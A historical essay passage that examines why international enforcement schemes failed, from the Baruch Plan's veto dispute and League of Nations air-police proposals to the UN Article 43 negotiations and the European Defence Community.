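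Baruch had argued for the clause in June, saying that simple promises to renounce weapons had failed and that no country would give up a winning weapon for words alone. If the treaty fixed the punishment beforehand and nobody could block it, a violator could not gain time by prolonging the debate. In April, John Hancock, a banker on Baruch's staff, had heard Oppenheimer predict that Americans would act quickly against a violator. Hancock wrote in his *Memorandum of Conversation* that everyone had known about German and Japanese rearmament before the war and had done nothing. He doubted that Americans would use atomic bombs on a country merely for breaking the rules, and called this "the crux of the issue".

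Hancock's example is a good objection to relying on a warning, but it also counts against Baruch's remedy of fixed rules and a vote without a veto. When German troops entered the Rhineland in 1936, treaties already defined the move as a violation. The League Council found Germany in breach, and Germany could not block the finding. Still, no government was willing to fight to drive the troops out.

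Lippmann, Acheson and Wallace were right about a great power, but their argument was incomplete. Wallace assumed that the other signatories could lawfully attack a violator whenever they chose, but the Charter forbids states to use force except in self-defence or with the Council's authority. A government that seizes a reactor on its own soil has not attacked anyone. The veto would therefore have affected whether a war was legal, and perhaps how many countries joined it. The American proposal to widen the meaning of "armed attack" could have solved much of this problem without changing the veto. Acheson told Ross that Baruch's own staff were looking to Article 51 to resolve the dispute, though he did not think the idea very important.

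The critics also said little about smaller states, which Acheson set aside as "not our problem". Yet Washington thought a violation might come from a Soviet ally, and in that case the veto could matter a good deal. The other powers might have been willing to punish a small country on the Council's orders, but not over a Soviet veto. Baruch's clause would have been most useful against violators too weak to fight a world war.

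### The vote of 30 December 1946

The UNAEC consisted of the eleven Security Council members and Canada, and no member had a veto there. It made little progress after the opening speeches. In the autumn, a committee of scientists reported that they saw no technical reason why control should be impossible, but their report did not bring the American and Soviet governments closer.

On 29 October Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, attacked the plan in the General Assembly. He warned that one side's atomic bombs might be met with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else" from the other. Soviet documents described in the historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, show that Molotov and Stalin also worried about how their position looked. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, had written home on 12 October that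 the Soviet Union appeared to oppose any kind of verification. On 7 November Molotov asked Stalin for permission to propose special inspection bodies within the Security Council's system, where the veto would protect Soviet interests. Stalin agreed two days later.

Baruch wanted a vote before the Council's membership changed at the end of the year. Acheson doubted that Baruch had the ten votes he counted on, and knew that the British disagreed with him. Benjamin Cohen of the State Department added that some countries might agree with Baruch but still not want to vote against the Russians. The officials decided to let Baruch go ahead, but to treat the vote as a record of progress rather than a final break. Franklin Lindsay's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1946) records a suggestion by Baruch's staff that the report set out the American and Soviet positions separately, so that Moscow could change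 its mind later without having publicly rejected the plan.

Baruch submitted his text on 5 December. Gromyko sent it to Moscow on the 16th in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (1946). The final version kept Baruch's principle that no violator should have a legal right to escape the penalties, through the veto or otherwise. On 30 December ten members of the UNAEC voted for the report. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and nobody voted against.

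Accounts of this vote often get the body or the date wrong. Zaidi and Dafoe place it in the Security Council, while OSTI and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* date it to 31 December, the day the report went to the Council. An American government chronology in the archive of ICAAD, an advocacy group, gives both correctly. The UNAEC could only make recommendations, so the Soviet Union had no need to stop this one. Truman, in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, called the result "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal", but it also reflected how reliably the United States won votes at the UN.

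### The end of the UNAEC

Baruch resigned on 4 January 1947, leaving the veto question to the Security Council. Time observed that the members would finally have to face it there, but they avoided it for another year and a half. In March 1947 the Council sent the problem back to the UNAEC and asked for a second report.

The Soviet delegation then made a small concession, proposing that the control body follow its own rules and decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Wu thinks the Americans missed an opportunity to ask which cases the Soviets meant and move the discussion from the veto to the authority's daily work. She blames Baruch's inflexibility, but he had already left, so his successors share the responsibility. The offer did not cover punishment, so the two sides might have agreed on how inspectors would make routine decisions and still disagreed about what to do with a violator.

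In June 1947 the Soviet government proposed a control commission that would inspect declared plants but not own them. The majority still insisted on international ownership. In April 1948 it rejected the Soviet proposals, saying that they "ignore existing technical knowledge", and in May it admitted in its third report that the talks had reached a stalemate. The Soviet Union used its veto on 22 June 1948, when nine of the Council's eleven members voted to approve the UNAEC's work. The General Assembly kept the discussions going until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. In January 1952 the Assembly dissolved the UNAEC and gave its work to a new Disarmament Commission.

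### Explanations of the failure

Stalin's determination to have his own bomb is the strongest single explanation. The negotiations did not slow the programme he had ordered in August 1945. Stalin followed the UN talks carefully, but Holloway warns against taking this as a sign that he wanted an agreement. Stalin also wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, which required a respectable counter-proposal. Holloway quotes Gromyko, who said forty years later that he was sure Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his weapons either. By this account, Stalin's decision depended partly on what he expected the Americans to do.

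American support for control was weak as well. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. The army was shrinking, and Bechhoefer judged that by January 1947 Soviet acceptance of the plan would have left the United States "naked". Many officials also saw no hurry to trade the American atomic monopoly for a treaty, because they expected the monopoly to last. General Groves thought the Soviet Union had only low-grade uranium and an industry too backward to use it quickly.

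The American and Soviet governments were quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and the Americans had uncovered Soviet atomic spies, so each suspected the other's proposals were tricks. The United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini in the Pacific less than a month after Baruch's speech. Some historians give more weight to American choices like this one. Wu argues that Washington concentrated on making the plan effective and gave little thought to what the Soviet Union could accept. She reports another author's suggestion that American recognition of a Soviet sphere in Eastern Europe might have persuaded Moscow to accept some inspection, though she adds that nobody could prove it. Shane Maddock goes further and treats the plan as a propaganda ploy, and Melvyn Leffler and David Painter have also questioned whether it was a genuine attempt at cooperation.

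Acheson and the consultants plainly hoped for an agreement when they started, so the charge of propaganda is too simple for the whole American side. It fits the later months better. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes, as the Soviet government was.

Domestic politics and the choice of Baruch explain less of the plan's failure. Congress was debating who should control atomic energy at home, which took up the scientists' time and divided opinion along party lines. Truman needed a representative whom conservatives would accept, and he chose Baruch, who made the veto a public test and could not easily retreat from it. A more flexible delegate might have kept the talks friendlier, but even the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which did not propose removing the veto, would have put foreign managers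 in Soviet mines and reactors. The disputes over ownership and when the Americans would destroy their bombs continued after Baruch left.

Zaidi and Dafoe therefore judge that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The record supports them. Without Baruch, Stalin would still have wanted a bomb, and a more trusting Stalin would still have faced an American government that would not disarm first. But these causes were linked. Each government armed partly because it expected the other to do so, and a large change in 1945 could have altered several causes at once. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly caution that the episode is a single case, in which one large shock might have led to a different result. They advise readers to learn more from how the people involved formed their beliefs and made decisions than from the outcome.

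They think only large changes might have saved international control. The Soviet Union might have accepted a junior position, perhaps under a different leader if Stalin had died in 1945. The two countries might have had fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia, or leaders who feared an arms race far more. They might also have started with equal atomic and conventional forces, which would have made a fair exchange easier to find. In 1946 the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union had the larger army, and neither could give up its advantage without relying on the other to follow.

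## Plans for an international army and air police under the League of Nations

Between the world wars, French ministers and British campaigners tried to give the League of Nations its own force so that it would not have to depend on members' armies to punish a violator, as the UN would have under the Baruch Plan. They had to decide who would command the force, where it would be based in peacetime, and how to keep a host government from taking its weapons.

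### A general staff for the League, 1919

Léon Bourgeois, a former French prime minister, sat on the commission that drafted the League's Covenant at the Paris peace conference. He had chaired a wartime committee that worked out the French scheme. Member states would keep contingents ready, a permanent international staff would plan their use, and the League would appoint a commander-in-chief when it decided to act. The troops would stay in their home barracks until then, so the force needed no foreign bases and no host could capture it. But any government could fail to send its contingent, and a violator would keep control of its own troops.

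Florence Wilson, in *Documentary History of the Treaty of Peace*, follows the French amendments through the minutes. One would have put national armaments under international control and prepared the way for a permanent international force. Another called for a permanent organisation to plan military measures and make them "immediately operative in all cases of emergency". Robert Cecil, a British delegate, offered as a concession Article 9 of the Covenant, which created a commission to advise the League Council on military questions. The French had wanted a staff that gathered its own information and acted on its own initiative, but this commission had to wait for the Council.

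President Wilson told the drafting commission that nations would accept a unified command in war but never in peacetime, and that a League army would replace national militarism with an international kind. American Foreign Relations' *Collective Security* notes that Americans also feared the League might summon their soldiers to fight. Cecil objected on principle to the League giving orders to a state's soldiers without that state's consent. According to *Formal commission is established on the League of Nations*, the American and British delegations both suspected that France was seeking another route to a permanent armed coalition. They had some reason for this suspicion, as a February 1919 press report, *Scheme to Safeguard France Against Sudden German Aggression*, connected the French amendment with Marshal Foch's demand that the Rhine become Germany's military frontier.

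Bourgeois thought the Covenant left members too free. One clause allowed them to act as they saw fit if the Council could not agree unanimously on a dispute. He said that the whole idea of obligation had disappeared and that states would have to make separate alliances. France did so, with Poland in 1921 and Czechoslovakia in 1924.

Accounts differ on how the amendment ended. Florence Wilson writes that the full conference rejected it on 28 April 1919, while a newspaper report, *Delegates Adopt Revised Covenant*, says the French dropped it after a short discussion. The Taranaki Daily News' *League of Nations* (1919) reported that the French foreign minister, Stephen Pichon, promised in July to keep pressing for the idea. Fisher (1938), in *A History of Europe*, defended the refusal of a League army on the grounds that the Covenant offered "as much world-government as the world can stand".

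### Tardieu's division of weapons

By 1932 the aeroplane had changed the debate over international enforcement. In *Technological Internationalism*, Waqar Zaidi (2021) shows that proposals for a world organisation with its own air force were taken seriously in politics from the 1920s to the 1940s. He links them to the fear of bombing, which grew as aircraft improved and could easily cross borders. British and American internationalists hoped to keep the peace by both controlling aircraft and using them.

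The World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932, a few days after Japanese aircraft had bombed Shanghai. In theory, delegates only had to fill in the numbers in a draft convention. André Tardieu, the French war minister, surprised them with a different plan before the general debate began. The plan (French Delegation, 1932) sorted aircraft by unladen weight and left experts to set the limits.

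| Aircraft | Who would hold them | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Light military aircraft | National air forces | None |
| Medium military aircraft | National air forces, but only in states that promise them to the League | Permanent League inspection; the League can call on them against an aggressor |
| Heaviest military aircraft | The League | The League chooses the bases and organises the command |
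| Small civil aircraft | Private or national owners | A weight limit, and no machines capable of military use |
| Large civil aircraft | An international air transport service under the League | The League can requisition them at any time |

Tardieu applied the rule for medium aircraft to heavy long-range artillery, large submarines and capital ships with guns above 8 inches or a tonnage above 10,000. A state could own these weapons only if it promised them to the League.

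He also proposed two forces made up of national contingents. A police force, available at all times, would have free passage to occupy an area where war threatened. The League would arrange its command and could inspect its units. France offered it a mixed brigade, a light naval division, and a group of reconnaissance and fighter aircraft. A stronger force would help any victim of aggression, and governments would have to send it more troops for a war nearby than for one on another continent. But these larger commitments would take effect only if the total reached an agreed minimum and the main powers contributed in fair proportion, so each government could wait for the others.

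The French plan gave the League no territory, so its heavy bombers would have been based in member states. Governments would promise not to impound the international airliners, but the plan included no such promise for the bombers and no force to guard either. If a host seized the bombers, the other members would have had to respond with whatever forces they had left. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report could count on about a year's warning after the seizure of an atomic plant, but a host with trained crews could fly a seized bomber the same day. The League's crews might have flown the bombers out before a seizure, but that depended on the crews' nationality, which the plan left open.

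Another weakness of the plan was that a state that suffered illegal bombing could immediately use all its aircraft, including those promised to the League, "on the sole condition" that it notified the League. No one had to confirm the raid first, so a state could act on a false claim. In August 1914 Germany had justified its declaration of war on France partly with a false story about French airmen bombing Nuremberg.

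Tardieu said the scheme would not work without compulsory arbitration, a definition of the aggressor and a guarantee of quick decisions, but he left the details for later. The League Council normally needed unanimity, so disagreement among its members might have delayed the use of the most heavily armed air force in the world.

### Keeping airliners from becoming bombers

A mechanic could fit bomb racks to a large airliner. If states had abolished bombers and left airlines alone, the advantage would have gone to the country with the biggest airline. In Europe that was Germany, which the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden to own military aircraft. Tardieu therefore called the internationalisation of civil aviation "the necessary condition" of his other air proposals. In 1936 the German air force flew a bomber version of the Junkers 52 airliner in Spain.

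Under the French plan, only the international service could build or fly large civil aircraft. A government could have a route to its colonies, but the League had to approve the number, type and weight of the aircraft and could make the government pay. To win over manufacturers, the French proposed to divide orders among national industries according to their capacity.

The conference took this part of the plan seriously. An April study by the League of Nations (1932) concluded that internationalisation would serve both security and clear economic interests. In July the conference passed a resolution against bombing from the air. A later League of Nations (1932) paper lists measures for enforcing it, including an international regime for civil aircraft exceeding the agreed limits. In November Stanley Baldwin, a leading member of the British government, warned the House of Commons that "the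 bomber will always get through". According to *World police for world peace* (2009), he did not expect fighters or disarmament to save British cities. He spoke well of abolishing air forces and controlling civil aviation together, though without much hope.

International airlines would have taken the largest aircraft away from governments, but the factories, designers and most of the pilots would still have been national. Dividing the airlines' orders among countries would even have helped each country's aircraft industry keep its skills. A government preparing for war could have begun building bombers in the same workshops, and the League would have had to find out in time to respond.

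### David Davies's tribunal and police force

David Davies, a Welsh Liberal politician with a family fortune from coal and railways, was Britain's most persistent advocate of a League force. Lawry (2022), in *Solving the 'Problem' of the Twentieth Century*, describes him as uneasy with the compromises of Westminster and finding a better use for his energy in the League. An Aberystwyth University review, *David Davies Force Book Review*, dates his idea of an international police force to his 1930 book *The Problem of the Twentieth Century*. He had probably raised it much earlier, since in Hansard's *International Police Force* (1919) a Major Davies asks whether the government is looking into such a force, and a minister refers him to the advisory commission under Article 9.

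Davies wanted a tribunal to settle disputes between states, including demands to change old treaties, and a police force to carry out its judgments. The review *David Davies The Problem of the Twentieth Century* quotes him calling sanctions the "connecting link" between justice and security. He expected governments to lose interest in armaments once they had both.

Davies proposed that national armies keep only the kinds of weapons they had used before 1914, and that the international police alone have newer ones, such as military aircraft, tanks and poison gas. A fairly small force could then defeat a large army. National contingents with older weapons would support it, under a single command with an international staff. Davies favoured Palestine, which Britain governed under a League mandate, as the headquarters. There the force would have been out of easy reach of the great powers' armies,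 which would have protected it better than a promise from a host government. It needed protection despite its newer weapons, because infantry with rifles can capture bombers on the ground.

New weapons would also have been a constant threat to the monopoly. A national laboratory might develop a better weapon than the police had, and the authority would have had to discover it and take it over before an army could use it. The Acheson–Lilienthal report assigned weapons research to its proposed authority for the same reason.

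Davies told the House of Lords in April 1934 that the Allies had managed a unified command during the war and could do so again in peacetime (Hansard, 1934). He added that the French government, as a responsible one, would not have proposed such a force unless it thought the idea workable. The wartime example is weaker than he suggested. In 1918 the Allies accepted Foch as commander because they were all fighting Germany and might otherwise have lost. The commander of an international police force would have had to prepare for war against any member, including those that supplied his officers.

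Much of the confidence in air policing came from its use in the colonies. Zaidi's book *Technological Internationalism and World Order* explains that aircraft seemed to have controlled huge imperial territories cheaply, so internationalists came to see them as the only weapon that could give a world organisation "teeth". But British airmen in Iraq were bombing villages that had no aircraft and few means of shooting one down, so their results were weak evidence of how a great power would react to the bombing of its capital.

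### Objections in Geneva and London

Time's *Arms for Disarmament* reported that German delegates called Tardieu's plan "a beautiful fable lacking a moral". They wanted equal rights. Versailles had limited Germany to 100,000 soldiers and denied it military aircraft, tanks and heavy artillery, while Tardieu's plan let France keep all three if it promised some of them to the League. In November 1932 France answered with a new plan (League of Nations, 1932) that offered Germany a gradual equalisation of military status, with "all question of re-armament being ruled out". In December the main powers accepted the principle of equality within a system of security for all, but they had not agreed on how to apply it when Hitler withdrew Germany from the conference and the League in October 1933. Davies had a better answer in principle, since every country would have lost the weapons that Germany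 had lost, but it required France and Britain to give theirs up.

The British government wanted to keep bombing in its empire. Its draft convention of March 1933 would have banned air bombing "except for police purposes in certain outlying regions". Other delegations could object that bombers kept for Iraq could also attack a European city. Tardieu's weight limits would have partly solved this problem, because the Royal Air Force could have policed Iraq with light aircraft. The limits did not help those who wanted to abolish military aviation altogether, and the British exception badly damaged their proposal.

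Many delegates believed the League force would mainly protect France. Cecil said the French had started "at the wrong end" and should first say what they would disarm. The Italians joked that Tardieu, facing 57 armed states, had proposed to create a 58th. Soviet propagandists had long predicted a capitalist super-army for use against Russia, and Time remarked that the plan matched their description. Time added that the United States would never put its forces at the League's disposal.

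Suspicion of France was largely justified. A. C. Temperley, a British military adviser at the conference, wrote that the plan's drafters "did not mean to disarm at all", and historian Thomas Davies's *France and the World Disarmament Conference* cites support for this from the French foreign ministry's archives. But France had been invaded in 1914 and had lost the guarantee that Britain and the United States offered it in 1919, so it was reasonable for France to want protection before disarming.

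A force that defended existing frontiers would also have favoured the countries that had gained territory in 1919. Supporters replied that the authority should be able to change treaties as well as enforce them. In the Commons in December 1933, one speaker wanted it to revise treaties and to move from diplomatic to financial and economic pressure before using armed force (Hansard, 1933). The power to revise treaties would have made the force fairer but harder for states to accept, since a tribunal could have ordered them to give up land.

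The conference's Air Committee discussed the French police proposal early in 1933. Its members included Germany, Japan, Italy and the Soviet Union, according to the foreign secretary's list in another Hansard (1933) record. By the end of the year, Japan had given notice to leave the League and Germany had left the conference. In June 1935, Anthony Eden told the Commons that reopening the discussions would serve no useful purpose before a wider understanding existed (Hansard, 1935). Time's *International Police* credits the New Commonwealth Society, which Davies founded in 1932, with keeping the idea alive in Britain. Article 45 of the UN Charter later asked members to hold air contingents ready for urgent action.

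### The Saar force of 1934–1935

The Spectator's *A Police for the League?* (1932) distinguished Tardieu's proposed police force from his plan to punish aggressors. It argued that a small force could be useful if it temporarily occupied a disputed area without fighting. Less than three years later, the League assembled such a force for the Saar, a coal-mining region between France and Germany that it had governed since 1920. Under the Treaty of Versailles, the inhabitants were to choose in January 1935 between Germany, France and continued League rule. The Nazis were intimidating their opponents in the region, and the League's governing commission doubted that its police could keep order.

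In December 1934 the League Council approved a force of about 3,300 soldiers for the plebiscite in the Saar. Britain sent some 1,500, Italy 1,300, and Sweden and the Netherlands about 250 each. The British general John Brind commanded them. They arrived before Christmas, patrolled during the vote on 13 January 1935, and hardly had to use force. About 90 per cent of voters chose Germany. The troops left within weeks, and Germany took over the territory on 1 March.

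Brind's force faced no threat from a host government because the League itself governed the Saar, which had no army. France and Germany had both agreed to the deployment, and neither supplied troops. Hitler expected to win the vote, so he had good reason not to disrupt it. The contingents needed no special weapons, their task had a fixed date, and they did not have to identify or defeat an aggressor.

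If Germany had sent its army into the Saar, the 3,300 soldiers there could not have stopped it, and the four governments that had sent them would have had to decide whether to go to war. In October 1935 Italy, which had supplied more than a third of the Saar force, invaded Ethiopia. The League imposed economic sanctions on Italy, but no member sent troops.

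## National forces on call for the Security Council, 1946–1948

The League had depended on its members to volunteer troops in a crisis, but the founders of the United Nations wanted governments to commit forces beforehand. They planned to use national forces rather than create an international army. Soldiers would stay in their own armies until the Security Council called for them, as in the French scheme of 1919, and officers from the five permanent members would plan their use.

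### Articles 43 to 47 of the Charter

Article 43 obliges UN members to supply troops, assistance and facilities, including rights of passage through their territory, but only under special agreements between the Council and a member or group of members. Each agreement would specify the number and types of troops a country would provide, their readiness and their general location. The country would then have to ratify it. In the United States, a 1945 law required Congress to approve any such agreement but allowed the president to then send the promised troops at the Council's call without asking Congress again.

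Article 44 lets a country outside the Council take part in decisions about its own contingent. Under Article 46, the Council and the Military Staff Committee do the planning, including for the air units held ready under Article 45. Article 47 establishes the committee, which consists of the permanent members' chiefs of staff or their representatives. According to the United Nations' *The Security Council*, a chapter of the organisation's first yearbook, the committee is responsible under the Council for the strategic direction of the forces. The Charter left the question of command for later.

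The committee first met in London in February 1946. On the 16th the Council directed it, as its first task, to study Article 43 from a military point of view and recommend what to do. The officers made little progress that year. In December the General Assembly urged the Council to speed up the work, and in February 1947 the Council told the committee to submit the basic principles by 30 April.

The committee met this deadline with a report of 41 articles. The United Nations' *Article 43* includes the report and the delegations' rival wordings. All five delegations accepted 25 of the articles. The Soviet delegation accepted two more, provided the others conceded on contributions, and the delegations disagreed over the remaining 14.

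### A borrowed force

Under the agreed articles, the units would come from the best-trained parts of national armies, navies and air forces. The permanent members would supply most of them at first, and countries unable to send troops could offer facilities instead. Nobody would urge a country to enlarge its forces or create a new branch to contribute. Each contributor would transport and supply its own men and keep reserves to replace them.

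Each government would have exclusive command of its contingent until the Council called for it. The contingent would then come under the Council's "control" ("subordination" in the Russian text), but its commander would still be a national officer who could communicate directly with his government "on all matters", and its soldiers would still be under national military law. A government that changed its mind during a campaign could therefore order its commander to stop, and the Council would have no troops of its own to replace the contingent.

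France and China wanted a clause letting governments take back their contingents in self-defence or in a national emergency. Both were fighting wars, France in Indochina and the Chinese government against the Communists. The other three delegations rejected the clause, which would have let a contributor withdraw its troops whenever it declared an emergency.

### Equal or comparable contributions

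The most serious dispute was over article 11 of the report, on what each permanent member would contribute. The Soviet delegation wanted all five to supply the same amount of land, sea and air power. The other four proposed "comparable" totals, with land, sea and air contributions that could "differ widely".

Under the Soviet rule, the weakest contributor sets the size of each component, so the Council gets five times what that member can supply. Suppose the five powers could spare 500, 300, 150, 100 and 20 bombers. Each could give only 20, so the Council would get 100 of the 1,070 available. Neither the Soviet Union nor China had an aircraft carrier in 1947, so a strictly equal force would have had no carriers, however many the Americans offered. The committee had already agreed not to press countries to create new branches, so it could not have asked the weaker members to catch up.

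Andrei Gromyko answered this objection in the Security Council on 6 June. He pointed out that the Council could make an exception if a permanent member asked for one, for instance because it could not match the others in aircraft (UN Security Council, *Hundred and Thirty-Ninth Meeting*, 1947). That would have excused China from supplying bombers. But the Council might still have had no carriers, because the United States would have needed an exception to supply more than the others, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed it. Strict equality would therefore have let any permanent member limit the size of the force.

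The comparable rule had a different weakness because nobody had a unit for comparing contributions. The officers had not worked out how many infantry divisions equalled a carrier or what a harbour was worth. Yet the American delegate, Herschel Johnson, wanted countries with few modern ships and aircraft to make up the difference with other forces or facilities.

Johnson based his case on the Second World War. He told the Council on 4 June that the United Nations had no "Maginot Line" to defend and needed a mobile force that could strike quickly and at long range (UN Security Council, *Hundred and Thirty-Eighth Meeting*, 1947). The force would need the bombers, carriers and landing craft that had defeated Japan, and he argued that members that already had such weapons should supply most of them. In practice this meant the United States, while the Soviet Union would probably have supplied a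 large share of the infantry. Soviet soldiers sent overseas might then have depended on American ships both ways.

Gromyko warned that such a force might be "used in the interests of individual powerful States". He also thought the Council needed only a small force, since the Allies had defeated Germany and Japan and the General Assembly had called for a general reduction of armaments. He argued that even the weaker powers could contribute equally to a small force without much difficulty.

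On 25 June the Council asked the Military Staff Committee how large the force should be. The United States proposed 20 divisions, with a large air force and navy. The Soviet delegation submitted no estimate, but Geib gives far smaller Soviet figures from a 1957 book by William Frye.

| Component | American proposal, June 1947 | Soviet figures, as reported later |
|---|---|---|
| Ground forces | 20 divisions, about 300,000 men | 125,000 men |
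| Bombers | 1,250 | 600 |
| Fighters | 2,250 | 300 |
| Battleships | 3 | None listed |
| Aircraft carriers | 6 | None listed |
| Cruisers | 15 | 5 or 6 |
| Destroyers | 84 | 24 |
| Submarines | 90 | None listed |

If the permanent members had contributed equally, each would have had to supply 250 bombers and 450 fighters to meet the American total. To meet the Soviet total, each would have had to supply 120 bombers, 60 fighters and 25,000 men, which was probably still too many bombers for China. Either force could have defeated most small countries, but the Soviet one could not have carried out the distant landings that Johnson had in mind, at least without borrowing more ships. Geib adds that Britain, France and China also wanted a smaller force than the Americans did, perhaps because they could not afford large contributions.

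### Bases, passage and withdrawal

The American, British and Chinese delegations wanted every special agreement to include a general guarantee of passage and of the use of available bases. Johnson recalled that American forces in the Pacific could not have struck Japan without bases nearby. France wanted each agreement to name the bases, with further agreements if the Council needed more.

The Soviet delegation rejected bases, arguing that Article 43 refers only to "facilities". It accepted rights of passage, but wanted the Council and the country concerned to agree on the duration and conditions separately each time. A government on the route to a war could then have delayed the troops by bargaining over terms. Gromyko replied that the Charter gave each state the right to decide what it would grant. He thought a general guarantee would be hardest on small countries, many of which would contribute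 mainly by letting other countries' troops through.

The delegations also disagreed about where to station the contingents between operations. The Americans, British and Chinese wanted to let each government keep its contingent anywhere it had a legal right to have troops. Johnson considered it an advantage that American forces were already spread around the world, since some could reach a crisis quickly. The Soviet delegation wanted contingents kept within their own borders, except in former enemy countries. That exception suited Moscow, which had troops in Germany, Hungary and Romania. Gromyko argued that foreign troops would put political pressure on their hosts, and that an agreement with the Council would make their presence almost permanent.

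The four other powers wanted the troops to leave "as soon as possible" after an operation, on a date set by the Council. The Soviet delegation wanted them home within 30 to 90 days unless the Council decided otherwise. This difference mattered because of the veto. If the Council had to set a date, a permanent member that wanted its troops to stay could veto every date proposed. Under the Soviet rule, the troops would have to leave by the deadline unless the Council voted to let them stay, and any permanent member could veto that.

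### The end of the negotiations

In June 1947 the Council provisionally adopted the 25 agreed articles. It then failed to settle article 11, even after asking the officers what they meant by "initial" contributions. It last discussed the report on 15 July and never reached the other disputed articles. The Military Staff Committee continued its own talks until they failed completely in August 1948, by which time the Soviet Union was blockading Berlin.

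Many accounts blame Soviet obstruction, and the report supplies much evidence for this. The Soviet delegation alone disagreed with the other four on nine of the 14 disputed articles. It also changed its view of the force. At San Francisco in 1945, Gromyko had quoted Stalin as wanting the new organisation to have as many troops as it needed to suppress aggression. Stalin was thinking of Germany, which he expected to recover within a generation. Two years later, Gromyko cited Germany's defeat as a reason for keeping the force small. The Soviet government probably now expected the force to serve American purposes.

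Geib takes this fear seriously, since the United States had a reliable majority at the UN and would have supplied much of the striking power. One objection is that the veto already protected the Soviet Union and its allies. Fernand van Langenhove, the Belgian delegate, complained that the scheme did not cover aggression by a great power, the only kind likely to break world peace.

The veto did not deal with all the Soviet objections. The Soviet Union could have vetoed a Council attack on itself, but once the special agreements were in force, it could not have used the veto to remove foreign bases near its border or to end an operation that another permanent member wanted to continue. Fear of a force dominated by rivals therefore explains the Soviet position on bases, location and withdrawal fairly well.

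It explains the demand for equal contributions less well. The United States would have had the same bombers and carriers however few of them it promised to the Council. Equal contributions did protect the Soviet Union's standing as one of five equal powers. They also helped keep the force small, which was useful to a government that expected to be outvoted.

The five governments had little to lose if the talks failed, a point missing from both explanations. A force that could not fight a great power was useful only against smaller countries, and the great powers could send their own troops against those. In March 1947, while the committee was writing its report, Truman asked Congress for military aid to Greece and Turkey outside the United Nations. Even if the Council had agreed on article 11, it would still have had to settle the other disputes and then negotiate separate agreements that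 each country had to ratify.

### The Korean command and Uniting for Peace

When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Council had no Article 43 forces, so it improvised a command. The Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings because the Chinese Nationalist government, by then in Taiwan, still held China's seat. He was therefore absent on 27 June, when the Council recommended that members help South Korea. On 7 July it recommended that contributors put their troops under a unified command led by the United States, which it asked to name the commander. Truman chose General Douglas MacArthur, and the Military Staff Committee took no part in these arrangements.

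This arrangement avoided the quarrel over equal contributions because each government chose what to send. Sixteen countries provided combat troops, but most of the soldiers were American or South Korean. The Council asked the United States for reports but did not direct the campaign. In April 1951 Truman dismissed MacArthur from command of the UN force without asking the Council. The United States had roughly the kind of control Gromyko had warned about in 1947, although North Korea had started the war and most UN members supported the response.

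The Soviet delegate returned in August 1950 and could again veto Security Council decisions. The Americans turned to the General Assembly, which adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution on 3 November. Under it, if a veto prevents the Council from responding to a threat to the peace, the Assembly can meet within 24 hours and recommend collective measures. For a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, these can include armed force. The Assembly also asked members to keep units in their national forces that could quickly serve the United Nations if the Council or the Assembly recommended it.

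Andrei Vyshinsky, the Soviet foreign minister, objected that the plan bypassed both the Council and the Military Staff Committee. A proposed panel of military experts particularly annoyed him. Geib quotes him picturing the Secretary-General as the Assembly's commander-in-chief, "riding on a white horse". His legal argument had some force, since the Charter gives the Council the power to order military action, but the Assembly had claimed only a power to recommend it. A government could therefore keep a unit ready and still refuse to send it, whereas an Article 43 agreement would have legally bound it to send the troops it had promised. Few governments offered anything definite. In 1956 the Assembly met under the resolution and sent a force to Egypt, but as peacekeepers with Egypt's consent.

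### Attempts to revive Article 43

In November 1950 the Assembly urged the Council to apply Article 43 as soon as possible, but the Council did not take this up. The Assembly rejected a proposal to use Article 106 in the meantime. That article requires the five permanent members to consult one another about joint action until enough special agreements are in force.

The Soviet Union itself later tried to revive the Military Staff Committee, where its officers would have had an equal place. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Soviet government wanted the committee to help coordinate the naval blockade. The Council mentioned the committee in its resolution as one possible means of coordination, but the navies stayed under national command.

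In his 1992 proposal to reopen the negotiations, Boutros-Ghali made a more modest case than Johnson had. He accepted that such forces might never be large enough to face a major modern army, but thought they would be useful against weaker opponents. The United States had just fought the Gulf War under its own generals and had little reason to take part.

In 2004 a panel appointed by Secretary-General Kofi Annan recommended removing the Military Staff Committee from the Charter. The following year, governments instead asked the Council to review the Committee's composition, mandate and working methods. The Committee's officers still meet regularly, although they have no Article 43 forces to direct.

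## The merged European army that France rejected in 1954

On 27 May 1952, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty to merge most of their armed forces into a European Defence Community (EDC), with a common budget and an executive independent of any government. With a few exceptions, they would have given up their national forces in Europe, whereas soldiers lent to the Security Council under Article 43 would have stayed in their own armies. No other group of independent states has gone so far towards a supranational army by signed treaty. Four of the six approved the treaty before the French parliament rejected it.

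### The Pleven Plan

When the Korean War began in 1950, the United States wanted West German troops to help defend Western Europe. The Allies had abolished the German army after 1945, and few people in France wanted it back. The French prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a way to use German soldiers without re-creating a German army. Jean Monnet, who had also drawn up the French plan for pooling coal and steel, devised the scheme, according to UEF's *Historical Documents*, a collection from a European federalist movement.

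In *Statement by René Pleven on the establishment of a European army* (1950), Pleven told the National Assembly that German divisions and a German defence ministry would sooner or later revive German militarism. He proposed a European minister of defence, answerable to the member governments and an assembly, with the same powers over the European army that a national minister has over a national one. Countries would contribute men "at the level of the smallest possible unit". He said that placing national units side by side would "merely mask a coalition of the old sort".

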